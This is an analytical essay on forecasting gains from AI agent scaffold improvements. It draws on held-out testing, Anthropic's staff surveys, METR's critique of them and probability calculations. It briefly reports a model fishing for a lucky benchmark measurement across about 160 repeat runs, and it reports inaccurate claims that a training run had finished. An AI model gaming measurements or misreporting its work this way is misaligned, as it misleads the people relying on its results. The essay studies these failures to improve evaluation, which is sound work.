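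Reading the edits will catch an obvious hint like this one. VeRO makes that easier by saving every change as a separate version, and it also prevents the coding agent from opening the test tasks. An instruction that sounds general but fits only one task is harder to spot. A search may also bring in hints from outside. The search method in the Terminal-Bench comparison normally includes an agent that looks for scaffolds other people have already tuned for the benchmark, but the researchers turned that agent off to measure the search itself.

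The best protection is a held-out test. An evaluator divides the tasks into three sets before the search begins. The search program can use the first set to analyze failures and the second to choose among candidate scaffolds, but it has no access to the third. The evaluator runs the chosen scaffold and the baseline on the third set once. If anyone uses the result to make more changes, the next test needs new tasks.

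The Terminal-Bench study used 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a scaffold and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the scaffold found by the search raised Opus 4.6's score by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 points. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. With only 34 tasks and two runs of each, the test could have missed a gain of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as large as those reported for Self-Harness.

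The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different search methods and models, and Self-Harness started from lower scores. A model that solves 40% of terminal tasks may still make many mistakes that a simple rule can prevent. The Terminal-Bench researchers suggest that a shell and a basic prompt were already enough for most of the tasks their stronger models could solve.

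Gains were much larger on unfamiliar games, where an agent could change its own scaffold while it played. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% when it kept refining its play in a fixed scaffold and 77.5% when it could also edit its memory, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. Both setups had the same budget of 2,000 actions, so extra actions don't explain the difference. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens and tracking routes, and on one game these tools raised Terra's score from 11.8% to 100%.

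Letting the agent revise its scaffold also raised scores in Claude Code and Codex. On five longer games, with 12 hours for each, the average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4 in Codex.

These gains apply to one game at a time. A note about a game's rules is a legitimate result if the agent learned it through play and within its budget, but it won't help with the next game. The ability to edit the scaffold during a task does carry over. A developer can add it once, and each later user's inference budget then covers the scaffold work.

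### More reliable success and newly solvable tasks

A genuine gain can come from solving the same tasks more often or from solving tasks the agent couldn't solve before. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) separated the two by running scaffolds found with Meta-Harness up to 128 times on each task. The success rate on a single attempt measures how reliable the agent is, while the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts roughly measures what it can do at all.

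On LawBench, where the model had to predict the charges in legal cases, the improved scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt score by 25.14 points. With 64 attempts per task, it solved 56 of the 100 tasks at least once, only 3 more than the baseline scaffold. The baseline also solved 49 of those 56, and the improved scaffold's more frequent success on these 49 tasks accounted for 21 points of the single-attempt gain.

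On a single attempt, GPT-OSS-20B in the improved scaffold beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the baseline by 16 points. The larger model overtook it at 11 attempts and was 4 points ahead at 64.

Given many attempts, a model that guesses differently each time will eventually get some answers right by luck. The baseline scaffold on LawBench also showed the model a new selection of examples on each attempt, which probably made its answers more varied. The model may therefore have solved some of the 53 tasks by luck, and the 3-point difference may understate how many more tasks the improved scaffold made solvable without luck.

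Scaffolds can make some tasks newly solvable by changing what information the model receives. One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The baseline scaffold repeated the original question as its second search and missed the relevant article in all 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

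Such cases were less common among the hardest questions. The improved scaffolds solved 71% to 73% of the hard HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 71% for the baseline and 78% for a larger model in the baseline scaffold. The improvement was greater on the hard tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, from 83% to between 89% and 92%. The same model also reached 92% with no change of scaffold when it was told to reason more.

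The improvements carried over poorly to new kinds of text classification. Kim and colleagues tried the LawBench scaffold on three datasets that the search had not used. It raised the single-attempt score slightly on two of them, but with 64 attempts it solved fewer tasks than the baseline on all three.

For automation, greater reliability can matter as much as new abilities, because a task that an agent completes 95% of the time is much easier to delegate than one it completes 30% of the time. But greater reliability on familiar tasks won't let a model take over a job that also includes tasks it can never complete.

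An evaluator can estimate how much of each kind of gain to expect by running the baseline scaffold perhaps 20 times on every task. If the agent succeeds occasionally, better checking or clearer instructions may be enough to make it reliable. If it never succeeds, the evaluator should look for a missing tool or missing information before forecasting a gain. Twenty failures don't prove that a task is impossible, because an agent with a 10% chance of success on each run would fail all 20 about one time in eight.

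## Asking the staff who use the model, and reading its failures

It is hard to test with software whether a model could soon take over a job, because much of any job consists of long, loosely defined assignments that no grader can score. A developer can instead ask the people who already give the model such work. Staff notice things that benchmarks don't measure, such as how often they have to step in. But survey results also depend on who answers, how the question is worded, and how well each person knows the model.

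### Anthropic's surveys, from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview

In autumn 2025 Anthropic asked seven of its staff whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could automate the work of a junior researcher, and none thought it could.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 people, mostly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research and engineering work, and kept notes and transcripts. The survey would count as ruling out the threshold if fewer than half of them thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of them thought it could fully automate one, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with significant caveats. The median estimate of the boost was twofold.

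Most of these participants would rather have lost Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, and Anthropic concluded that the harness contributed more to their productivity than the model did. That conclusion seems too strong, because someone who lost Opus 4.5 could presumably have used an older Claude model in Claude Code, while someone who lost Claude Code would have lost the whole scaffold. The question compared one generation of model progress with everything a scaffold does, so the answers are weak evidence of how much three more months of work on Claude Code would add.

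The Opus 4.6 survey was the first to include the question about three months of scaffolding and tooling improvements, which made it a forecast. Anthropic also chose a broader group of sixteen people, including some in infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. However, people who rarely use a model know less about its limits.

Eleven of the sixteen thought replacement unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers that didn't fit that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of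 the sixteen believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

Of 18 respondents asked about Mythos Preview, one thought Anthropic already had an entry-level replacement, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of scaffolding iteration. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as the numbers for Opus 4.6 had, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

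| Model | Respondents | Asked about future scaffolds? | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | No | 0 said it could automate a junior researcher | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | No | 0 said it could; 2 called it near-complete | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 16, broader group | Yes | 2 already, 3 likely, 11 unlikely | 0, according to Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | Yes | 1 already, 4 at 50%, 13 others | No follow-up |

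Staff gave similar first answers about the last two models. Five of 16 people (31%) gave one of the higher answers for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 (28%) did so for Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap on many benchmarks. The samples are too small to show whether opinion changed. If they were random samples of staff, the 95% intervals would run from about 11% to 59% for Opus 4.6 and from about 10% to 53% for Mythos Preview. Respondents may also set a higher bar as they learn which parts of a junior researcher's job the models still can't do.

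Estimates of productivity have the same problem. The mean boost fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, although the newer model was better on most tests and the median was 100% both times. The most likely reason is that the mix of respondents changed. Anthropic described the later estimates as more modest than those from surveys of superusers. The later estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, so a few enthusiasts could shift the mean a lot.

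Anthropic also relied less on the survey for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, where it based its decision primarily on the staff's answers. Its main stated reason for concluding that Mythos Preview had not reached the relevant threshold was its own daily use of the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and observing their research. Such a judgment can draw on far more evidence than a short survey, but outsiders cannot check it, and Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to make the basis for it clear to others.

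### METR's criticisms of the survey

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 survey after Anthropic shared the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. One of its most serious objections was to the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% had to choose the same option. Even if every respondent had chosen it, the probability could have been anywhere from 0% to 50%, a range METR considered too wide to offer much assurance.

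METR also thought the wording might lead people toward low answers. The form was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out. Its opening sentence described the survey as one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." METR considered the wording a minor issue, but it could still influence employees who are unsure, since they would know what the company expects before they answer.

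The follow-up was a problem because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. The selection would cause bias even without any pressure. If a quarter of all respondents misread the question, that would include two or three of the eleven who answered "unlikely", and some of them might have raised their estimates after a conversation. Because Anthropic talked only to the other five, it could correct only the mistakes that overstated the risk.

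Anthropic's later work on Mythos Preview has the same weakness. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These checks are a good reason to distrust first impressions, but Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias.

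METR also treated the small sample as a minor issue. If the sixteen people were a random sample and all of them had said no, up to about 17% of staff could still have disagreed. For the seven people in the Sonnet 4.5 survey, the figure is 35%. A larger survey would narrow these ranges, but it would not help much if nobody at the company knows what a better scaffold could do.

METR's most basic doubt is whether staff can judge such questions accurately at all. It was especially skeptical that people could estimate the upper limit of elicitation for a model they had not used much. Mythos Preview first became available for wide internal use on February 24, six weeks before Anthropic published the survey, so few respondents can have used it for long.

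METR based its skepticism partly on its own randomized trial, published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%.

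That slowdown is out of date as a guide to current tools. METR started a second experiment later in 2025, and its February 2026 estimates pointed toward a speedup, though the intervals were also consistent with no effect. METR considered the new estimates unreliable, partly because many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

The first trial is still relevant because its developers were wrong about the direction of AI's effect on work they had just finished, and Anthropic's staff had a harder question, about software that did not yet exist. But the trial doesn't show which way to correct the staff's answers. The developers overestimated what AI did for them, while METR's complaints about the survey's wording and follow-up suggest that it understated what Opus 4.6 could do. These biases could cancel, or either could be larger.

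METR dropped two issues from its final review because it expected Anthropic to correct them in its risk report. The report would restore the word "modest" before "scaffolding" and no longer imply that every participant had said the model fell short. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five people it contacted never answered the question directly and "was clearly answering something different." More accurately, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR kept its criticism of the answer options. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about Opus 4.6, though largely because of other evidence.

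### How little the Mythos Preview answers establish

A forecaster could turn the Mythos Preview survey into an average probability that three months of scaffolding iteration would produce an entry-level replacement, but would have to assume probabilities for the 13 people who gave neither of the higher answers, because Anthropic did not publish the answer options. If the form again had "below 50%" as its lowest option, each of the 13 could have meant anything from 0% to almost 50%.

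Counting the person who thought the company already had a replacement as 100%, and the four others as 50% each, gives these limits:

lowest average = (1 × 100% + 4 × 50% + 13 × 0%) / 18 = 17%

highest average = (1 × 100% + 4 × 50% + 13 × 50%) / 18 = 53%

The average would be 20% if the 13 had a typical estimate of 5% in mind, and 35% if they had 25% in mind. The published counts are equally consistent with both.

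The range depends on other guesses too. If the four chose an option that meant "50% or more", the upper limit would rise to 64%. One person answered "already," which accounts for nearly 6 points of every average. The range for the other 17 is 12% to 50%. If that one respondent had an easier threshold in mind, as some did in the Opus 4.6 survey, the range without them would be the better one.

The average also mixes beliefs about what the model can do now with beliefs about how much scaffold work would help. Someone who answers "already" expects nothing from better scaffolds, because they think the model can do the job now. Someone who gives a 50% chance after three months might think that the chance depends entirely on a better scaffold, or that the model is already borderline and scaffold work would barely help. To estimate the gain from scaffold improvement, the people running the survey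 have to ask for each person's probability both now and at the end of the period.

### A better question

METR recommends letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)." It also recommends using neutral wording, surveying more people, and publishing how much access each person had to the model and for how long.

The form should also specify what scaffold improvement to assume. Several people in the Opus 4.6 survey thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work. They said it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day, with some help, but that context, tooling and scaffolding held it back in ways that would take significant effort to fix. Anthropic also noted in the system card that some respondents thought a sufficiently powerful scaffold would already make Opus 4.6 a replacement. Respondents' answers therefore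 depended on how much scaffold work they had in mind.

A form that deals with these problems could read as follows:

> Below are ten assignments that your team recently gave to entry-level colleagues. The model will attempt each one without help, in today's best version of our scaffold, at a cost of up to $500 per assignment.
>
> 1. How many would it complete to the standard you expect of an entry-level colleague?
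> 2. Suppose five engineers work full time on the scaffold for three months. They may use AI agents and $1 million of computing, but may not change the model's weights. How many of the ten would the model then complete, within the same cost limit?
> 3. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the model can do the whole job of an entry-level colleague on your team today?
> 4. What would that probability be after the three months in question 2?
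> 5. Which change to the scaffold would help most, and what have you seen that makes you expect it to work?
> 6. About how many hours have you used this model, and in which tools?

The numbers are placeholders, but the form should contain specific numbers. The difference between the first two answers is a forecast of the scaffold gain on ordinary assignments. The difference between the next two is a forecast of that gain's effect on the whole job, which may be much smaller. A model that completes nine of the ten assignments may still be unable to do the job if assignments like the tenth come up every week.

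The developer can check the first answer immediately by running the assignments. If staff predict seven successes and the model completes only four, the developer has reason to distrust their three-month forecast too. After three months, the developer can run the same assignments again to see whose forecasts were accurate. Staff should answer separately before discussing the question, and if the developer asks one person to clarify an answer, it should ask everyone.

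### Sorting failures by what would fix them

The fifth question asks staff to explain what limits the model, and they can answer it better after reading the model's failures. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic described three failures that it considered representative of broader problems.

In the first, a user asked the model for a tutorial on adapting optimizations for graphics processors to a different kind of chip. The model produced a long interactive document, but its central argument was irrelevant because the model had not checked which method the company's production models used. The user found four factual errors over 38 turns. A requested "triple-check" turned up four more, including a function the model had invented. Later, the model misread a training run's target as its progress so far and reported that the run was complete.

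The second failure was about a simple fact. A user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model first answered correctly that it does, but gave an unfounded explanation for some code that seemed to assume otherwise. It then reversed itself, citing a rule it remembered from out-of-date documentation. When the user told it to run a test, it sent two short requests and found that the API accepted them.

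In the third, the model had finished optimizing some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. Its notes gave the typical time as about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473 as a new best result. That is about two standard deviations faster than typical, and chance alone would produce around four results that fast in 160 repeats of the same code.

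A scaffold could prevent parts of all three failures:

| Failure | Scaffold change that might help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function in a tutorial | Run every code sample before showing it | Errors in explanations that no program can run |
| Irrelevant central argument | Require a look at the production settings first | Choosing the wrong thing to check on the next topic |
| Training run reported as finished | A status tool that labels progress and target clearly | Misreading other unfamiliar data |
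| Contradictory answers about the interface | Run a cheap test before answering factual questions about software | Recognizing which beliefs need a test |
| Fishing for a lucky measurement | Measure each version a fixed number of times and report the median | The same habit where the scaffold doesn't control the measurement |

The measurement problem looks easiest to fix, since the scaffold can take the measurements instead of the model. The interface question also looks promising, because a general request to test the answer was enough. The tutorial is less promising, because the user asked for fact-checking twice and still found errors. Adding the same request to the prompt would probably not be enough, but a separate reviewer with access to the code might catch more.

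Anthropic doubts that better elicitation would generally fix such faults. This is meaningful evidence for a low forecast, because several full-time staff had already worked on them for months, which is probably more work than "modest" scaffolding improvements would involve. But Anthropic has not explained how much of that work went into scaffolds and how much into training, which weakens the evidence. Anthropic's doubt is also about the faults in general, so a scaffold could still fix the measurement failure completely and leave the model just as likely to make some other strange choice.

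The weaknesses staff reported can be sorted in a similar way. Respondents thought Mythos Preview was worse than an entry-level colleague at managing week-long ambiguous tasks, understanding the organization's priorities, taste, verification, following instructions, and judging what it knows. A scaffold can supply notes on priorities and force some verification. It is harder to see how one would supply taste, which in the Opus 4.6 survey meant things like finding simple solutions.

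A tight inference budget can also cause failures. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers attributed its failure to find the fifth to poor judgment about its own ideas, insufficient testing of hypotheses, overconfident conclusions and a tight time limit. Rerunning the task with more time would help separate the effect of the time limit from weaknesses in the model or its scaffold.

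Labels chosen by reading transcripts are guesses about what caused each failure, and an engineer can test them by intervening. The engineer first corrects any fault in the grader or test setup, then reruns the task several times with a general instruction or tool that contains nothing specific to the task. If the model now usually succeeds, a scaffold can probably fix the failure. If it still fails, the engineer can point out the particular mistake. Success with this hint shows that the model has the ability, but a scaffold would need its own way to find the mistake. If the model fails even with the hint, that suggests a limit of the model.

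Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks. The grader wrongly failed four, general changes fix ten, specific hints fix another fourteen, and nothing fixes the last twelve. After regrading, the baseline is 64%. Changes the engineer already knows how to make would raise the score to 74%, and a scaffold that could generate every hint itself would raise it to 88%. If the general changes cause no new failures and carry over to held-out tasks, the forecast gain is between 10 and 24 points. It should be much closer to 10 unless someone has a plausible plan for generating the hints.

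### What experiments add to the sorting

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of failures that a general change can fix. On data-science tasks, agents often judged a statistical model by its accuracy on the data they had used to fit it. The language model could hold some data back for a fair test, but did not do so reliably without a rule requiring it. On software-repair tasks, agents sometimes saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

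ReCreate is an automated scaffold search that relies on this kind of diagnosis. With GPT-5 mini attempting the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 optimizing the scaffold, it averaged 66.2% over thirteen sets of tasks, compared with 60.6% for the best competing method. Hao and colleagues found that removing the full transcripts lowered performance more than removing any other kind of evidence, which supports reading failures instead of looking only at scores.

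ReCreate gained 6 points on one set of data-science problems, but on two sets of software-repair tasks it beat the best alternative by only 1 and 2 points, and the 2-point difference is a single task. These small differences fit the finding from controlled comparisons that scaffolds make little difference to ordinary software repair. Diagnosing failures also required a strong model. With GPT-5 mini as the optimizer, ReCreate did worse than human-designed scaffolds in most areas, possibly because GPT-5 mini had trouble explaining why an agent failed or turning the explanation into a useful edit.

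To estimate how many failures come from the scaffold, Hao and colleagues ran GPT-4o in five leading open-source scaffolds on 300 software issues. All five scaffolds solved the same 52 issues. The best one solved 147, and the five together solved 184. They conclude that the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed and another solved are "scaffold-fixable", because the model was the same in each.

That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison has no control for luck. Running the best scaffold again would have solved some issues that it missed the first time. In Liu and Han's reruns, 13% of outcomes changed. At that rate, about 39 results would change here, and if half were improvements, a single rerun would solve about 20 new issues. The other four scaffolds are four more attempts, so luck could account for much or even all of the 37. The rate for GPT-4o may differ, since Liu and Han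 tested newer models on harder tasks. A fair control would be to run the best scaffold five times and compare its combined total with 184.

No single scaffold in the experiment solved 184 issues. Even if all 37 issues did need a different scaffold, an engineer would have to combine the useful features of all five without creating new conflicts, or run all five and pick the correct solution each time. The increase from 147 to 184, about 12 percentage points, is therefore an optimistic estimate of what the known designs could achieve together.

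None of the five scaffolds solved the remaining 116 issues. Many of these issues were probably beyond GPT-4o, but five failures don't prove that an issue was, especially if all five scaffolds lacked the same tool. Giving the model a specific hint on a sample of these issues would help show whether the limit was the model or the scaffolds.

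## Combining the evidence into a three-month estimate

The evidence on scaffolds includes a 36-point jump on CORE-Bench, coding comparisons in which the scaffold hardly mattered, and 35 releases of Qwen Code with no clear upward trend. An average of these results is of little use to a forecaster, because they have different baselines, budgets and tasks. It is better to start from the few past gains that resemble the one being forecast, correct them for known biases, and then adjust for the task, the model's own failures and the judgment of people who use it. The forecast should be a distribution, because a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know the chance of a large gain as well as the most likely gain.

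### Choosing past gains

A past gain is comparable if it was measured from a scaffold about as good as today's. Many published differences don't meet this condition. For example, Guo and colleagues found 20 models that had each been tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in at least three scaffolds. The median model scored 13.6 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, and the gap was at least 10 points for 14 of the 20.

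A gain of 13.6 points is too high to be typical of scaffold work, because few developers start from the worst scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA and 76.4% in a scaffold from Meta-Harness, the automated search method. Switching to the Meta-Harness scaffold would gain 1.7 points for a team already using Terminus-KIRA and 18.4 points for a team using Claude Code. But the 18.4-point gain would come from software that already exists, so it belongs in the baseline.

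The closest evidence for a forecast about a coding model's time horizon comes from METR's tests. Besides the two comparisons it published in February 2026, METR had tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. None of the five tests showed a major improvement over METR's plain scaffolds.

Five tests are enough to support a low median, but they are weak evidence about rare large gains. Even if 45% of such comparisons produced a major improvement, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in five. The tests also compare finished products, so they don't measure progress over time. The Qwen Code releases do measure it, and the best estimate from them was a gain of about 1.5 points in three months, with a small loss also possible.

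### Discounting for luck and extra compute

The winner of a scaffold search usually looks better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the excess. Suppose a search tests several candidates, their measured gains have a standard deviation σ, and a share h² of the variance comes from real differences between them. If the search chooses the best one on fresh tasks, its measured gain will exceed its true gain by an average of

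overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

where κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates, κ is about 1.54. If σ is 6 points and random error alone has a standard deviation of 5, then h² is 1 − 25/36, or 0.31. The best candidate will appear to be about 9 points better than the average one, but only about 3 of those points are real.

Accepting edits one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. If an edit truly lowers the score by 5 points and the test has a standard error of 5 points, the edit will appear to help about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to add 2.6 points on average.

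A forecaster often can't calculate the discount this way, because the source doesn't report how the rejected candidates did. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) offers a rough substitute by comparing the gains of automatically improved scaffolds on the search tasks with their gains on held-out tasks. With one benchmark excluded, the held-out gain was smaller in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in 8. Choosing the final scaffold on separate validation tasks raised held-out scores by 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 0.8 on a mathematics benchmark. Even with this selection step, the held-out gain was smaller than the original search gain in 14 of 16 settings.

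Halving a gain seems a reasonable start if it was measured only on the tasks used to choose the scaffold, but it may not be enough when those tasks were few. In *Bad Genius* (2026), a search chose a scaffold by its score on 30 questions. On new questions, that scaffold scored 67.1% and the unmodified one scored 76.9%, a loss of 9.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 16.9). A gain measured on held-out tasks needs little or no further discount for luck in the search, although its developers may still have published it because it was unusually good.

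A forecast should separately discount gains that come from extra compute, because leaderboards rarely hold compute fixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 13.5 points higher in the Meta-Harness scaffold than in a simpler one, Terminus 2, but it also read a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt instead of 79,000. Unless someone has run the simpler scaffold with the larger token budget, it is best to treat the published difference as an upper limit on what the scaffold's design contributed.

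### Adjusting for the task and the failures

Better scaffolds may help more on tasks that are longer or less familiar than the software repairs in most comparisons. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports results separately for its 51 hardest tasks. Kimi K3's overall scores in three scaffolds differed by only 1.7 percentage points, but it solved 41 of the hard tasks in one scaffold and 45 in the other two, a difference of 8 percentage points. Inkling solved between 21 and 32 of them, depending on the scaffold. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, so the choice of scaffold doesn't always matter more on hard tasks.

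*SWE Atlas* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks that require extensive searching through a codebase. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did notably better in Codex and Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, which had matched Claude Code on ordinary repairs. The models also made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in Codex and Claude Code, so extra work may account for some of the benefit. *MemoHarness* (2026), which describes a way for scaffolds to learn from past runs, likewise found larger gains on long, multi-step tasks than on short coding problems where the model already scored close to the maximum. These results justify allowing for a larger gain on long tasks, but not assuming one.

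The tasks a model always fails also limit how much a scaffold can improve its success rate. Kim and colleagues found that scaffold improvements mostly helped on tasks the model already solved some of the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that its GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a better scaffold made the agent always succeed on the mixed group but still fail the tasks it had always failed, the agent's success rate would rise from about 50% to about 67%.

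Few scaffolds could do that well in practice, so the share of sampled failures that general fixes remove is a more realistic guide. If most of the repeated failures have one cause that engineers know how to fix, the forecast should be well above the average gain in past comparisons. If the failures have many unrelated causes, it should stay close to that average.

Staff judgment is useful at this stage because people who have used the model may know about a fault that no benchmark tests or a major scaffold change already in development. Like outside forecasters, they should estimate the median and 90th-percentile gains for a specified budget. A yes-or-no opinion about whether the model could replace an employee is much harder to combine with measured gains.

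### An illustration: from 12 hours to 40

Suppose, as an illustration, that a model has a time horizon of 12 hours with today's best scaffold, and its developer wants to know whether three months of scaffold work alone could raise that to 40 hours. The new scaffold would have to multiply the horizon by 40/12, or about 3.33.

Gains in horizon are ratios, so a lognormal distribution is a convenient choice. It treats the logarithm of the gain as normally distributed, and a median and one other percentile are enough to define it. Say the forecaster chooses a median of 1.1× and a 90th percentile of 2×. The calculation has three steps:

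1. Find the standard deviation of the log gain. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above its median, so σ = (ln 2 − ln 1.1) / 1.28 = 0.47.
2. Find how many standard deviations the target is above the median: z = (ln 3.33 − ln 1.1) / 0.47 = 2.4.
3. Look up the chance that a normal variable is at least that far above its median, which is about 1%.

With a 90th percentile of 3×, σ is 0.78, the target is only 1.4 standard deviations above the median, and the chance is about 8%. Changing the median has much less effect:

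| Median gain | 90th percentile | Chance of reaching 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.5× | Below 0.001% |
| 1.1× | 2× | 0.9% |
| 1.1× | 3× | 7.8% |
| 1.1× | 4× | 14% |
| 1.3× | 2× | 0.3% |
| 1.3× | 3× | 7.5% |

Raising the median to 1.3× while keeping the 90th percentile at 2× makes 40 hours less likely, because the distribution becomes narrower. That probability depends almost entirely on the upper tail, where the evidence is weakest. Most of the known large gains were published because they were large, and METR's five tests cannot distinguish a 90th percentile of 2× from one of 3×.

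Each of these ratios corresponds to a success rate on 12-hour tasks. METR (2026) fitted a curve to Opus 4.6's results with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. On that curve, a gain of 1.1× means solving about one more 12-hour task in a hundred, a gain of 2× means solving 60% of them instead of 50%, and reaching a 40-hour horizon means solving 67%. METR found that occasional failures on very easy tasks made this curve too shallow. On a steeper curve, fitted as if those failures had not happened, reaching a 40-hour horizon would mean solving about 76%.

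The scaffold would therefore have to add 17 to 26 percentage points on tasks the model now solves half the time, which is far more than the usual difference between good coding scaffolds. A gain to 40 hours would almost certainly require fixing a serious mismatch between the scaffold and the model or task. A single lognormal curve represents that case poorly.

A forecaster could use two distributions instead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that today's scaffold has no serious mismatch, with a median gain of 1.1× and a 90th percentile of 1.5×, and a 10% chance that engineers will find and fix a serious mismatch, with a median gain of 2.5× and a 90th percentile of 5×. The chance of at least doubling the horizon is then 7%, lower than the 10% in the first calculation, but the chance of reaching 40 hours is 3%, about three times as high as before. Nearly all of that 3% comes from the mismatch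 case, so the forecaster should put the most effort into estimating how likely that case is.

The lognormal curve also has a problem at the lower end. With a median of 1.1× and a 90th percentile of 2×, it gives a 10% chance that the horizon falls to 0.6 times its present length or less. A developer would keep the old scaffold if the new one were worse, so any gain below 1× should count as 1×. This doesn't change the chance of reaching 40 hours.

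Suppose the forecaster estimates a 90th percentile gain of 2× from past comparisons and 3× from the staff's answers, which imply a 0.9% and a 7.8% chance of reaching 40 hours. If the forecaster gives the comparisons twice as much weight, the combined chance is (2 × 0.9% + 7.8%) / 3, or about 3%. The forecaster could then report a median gain of 1.1×, a 90th percentile of 2.3× and a 3% chance of reaching 40 hours, and add that this chance could be anywhere from 1% to 8% under other reasonable assumptions about the tail.

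The 12-hour baseline is also uncertain. METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes on all its tasks but at 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. The difference came mostly from a handful of public machine-learning tasks. If the lower figure is right, the scaffold would need a 5.6× gain to reach 40 hours, and the chances of 1% and 8% would fall to about 0.03% and 2%. But the interval for Opus 4.6 extends up to 66 hours. Read very roughly as a probability distribution, it implies about an 8% chance that the horizon was already above 40 hours before any further scaffold work. This 8% is probably too high, because most of the corrections METR considered would lower the estimate.

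A question about scaffold work alone should therefore be about the ratio of 3.33 rather than the 40 hours. METR (2026) notes that relative comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors than the horizons themselves, and the same should be true of comparisons between two scaffolds on the same tasks. METR's test set also has no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not confirm a 40-hour horizon. The developer could instead collect tasks that the model solves about half the time today and see whether it solves 67% to 76% of them with the new scaffold.

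### Avoiding double counting with trends

Forecasters can extend a trend in published results to estimate what the best AI system, rather than one fixed model, will do in three months. If horizons double every four months, a 12-hour horizon grows to about 20 hours in three months. Multiplying that by a 2× scaffold gain gives 40 hours, which is probably a serious overestimate because the trend already includes past scaffold improvements.

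Each point on METR's trend represents a model running in the scaffold METR chose for it. METR first runs a new model on a small set of development tasks, picks a suitable scaffold from options that include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fixes spurious failures. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original paper and did less for the others. The measured growth therefore includes any improvement in scaffolds or METR's tuning between one model and the next. Starace warns that forecasts based on such scores implicitly include this effect.

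METR's own extrapolation avoids counting scaffold gains twice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* extends the combined trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, and gives a central estimate of mid-2029, without multiplying the result by a separate scaffold gain. It discusses agentic training, computing power and the automation of AI research as reasons the trend might speed up or slow down.

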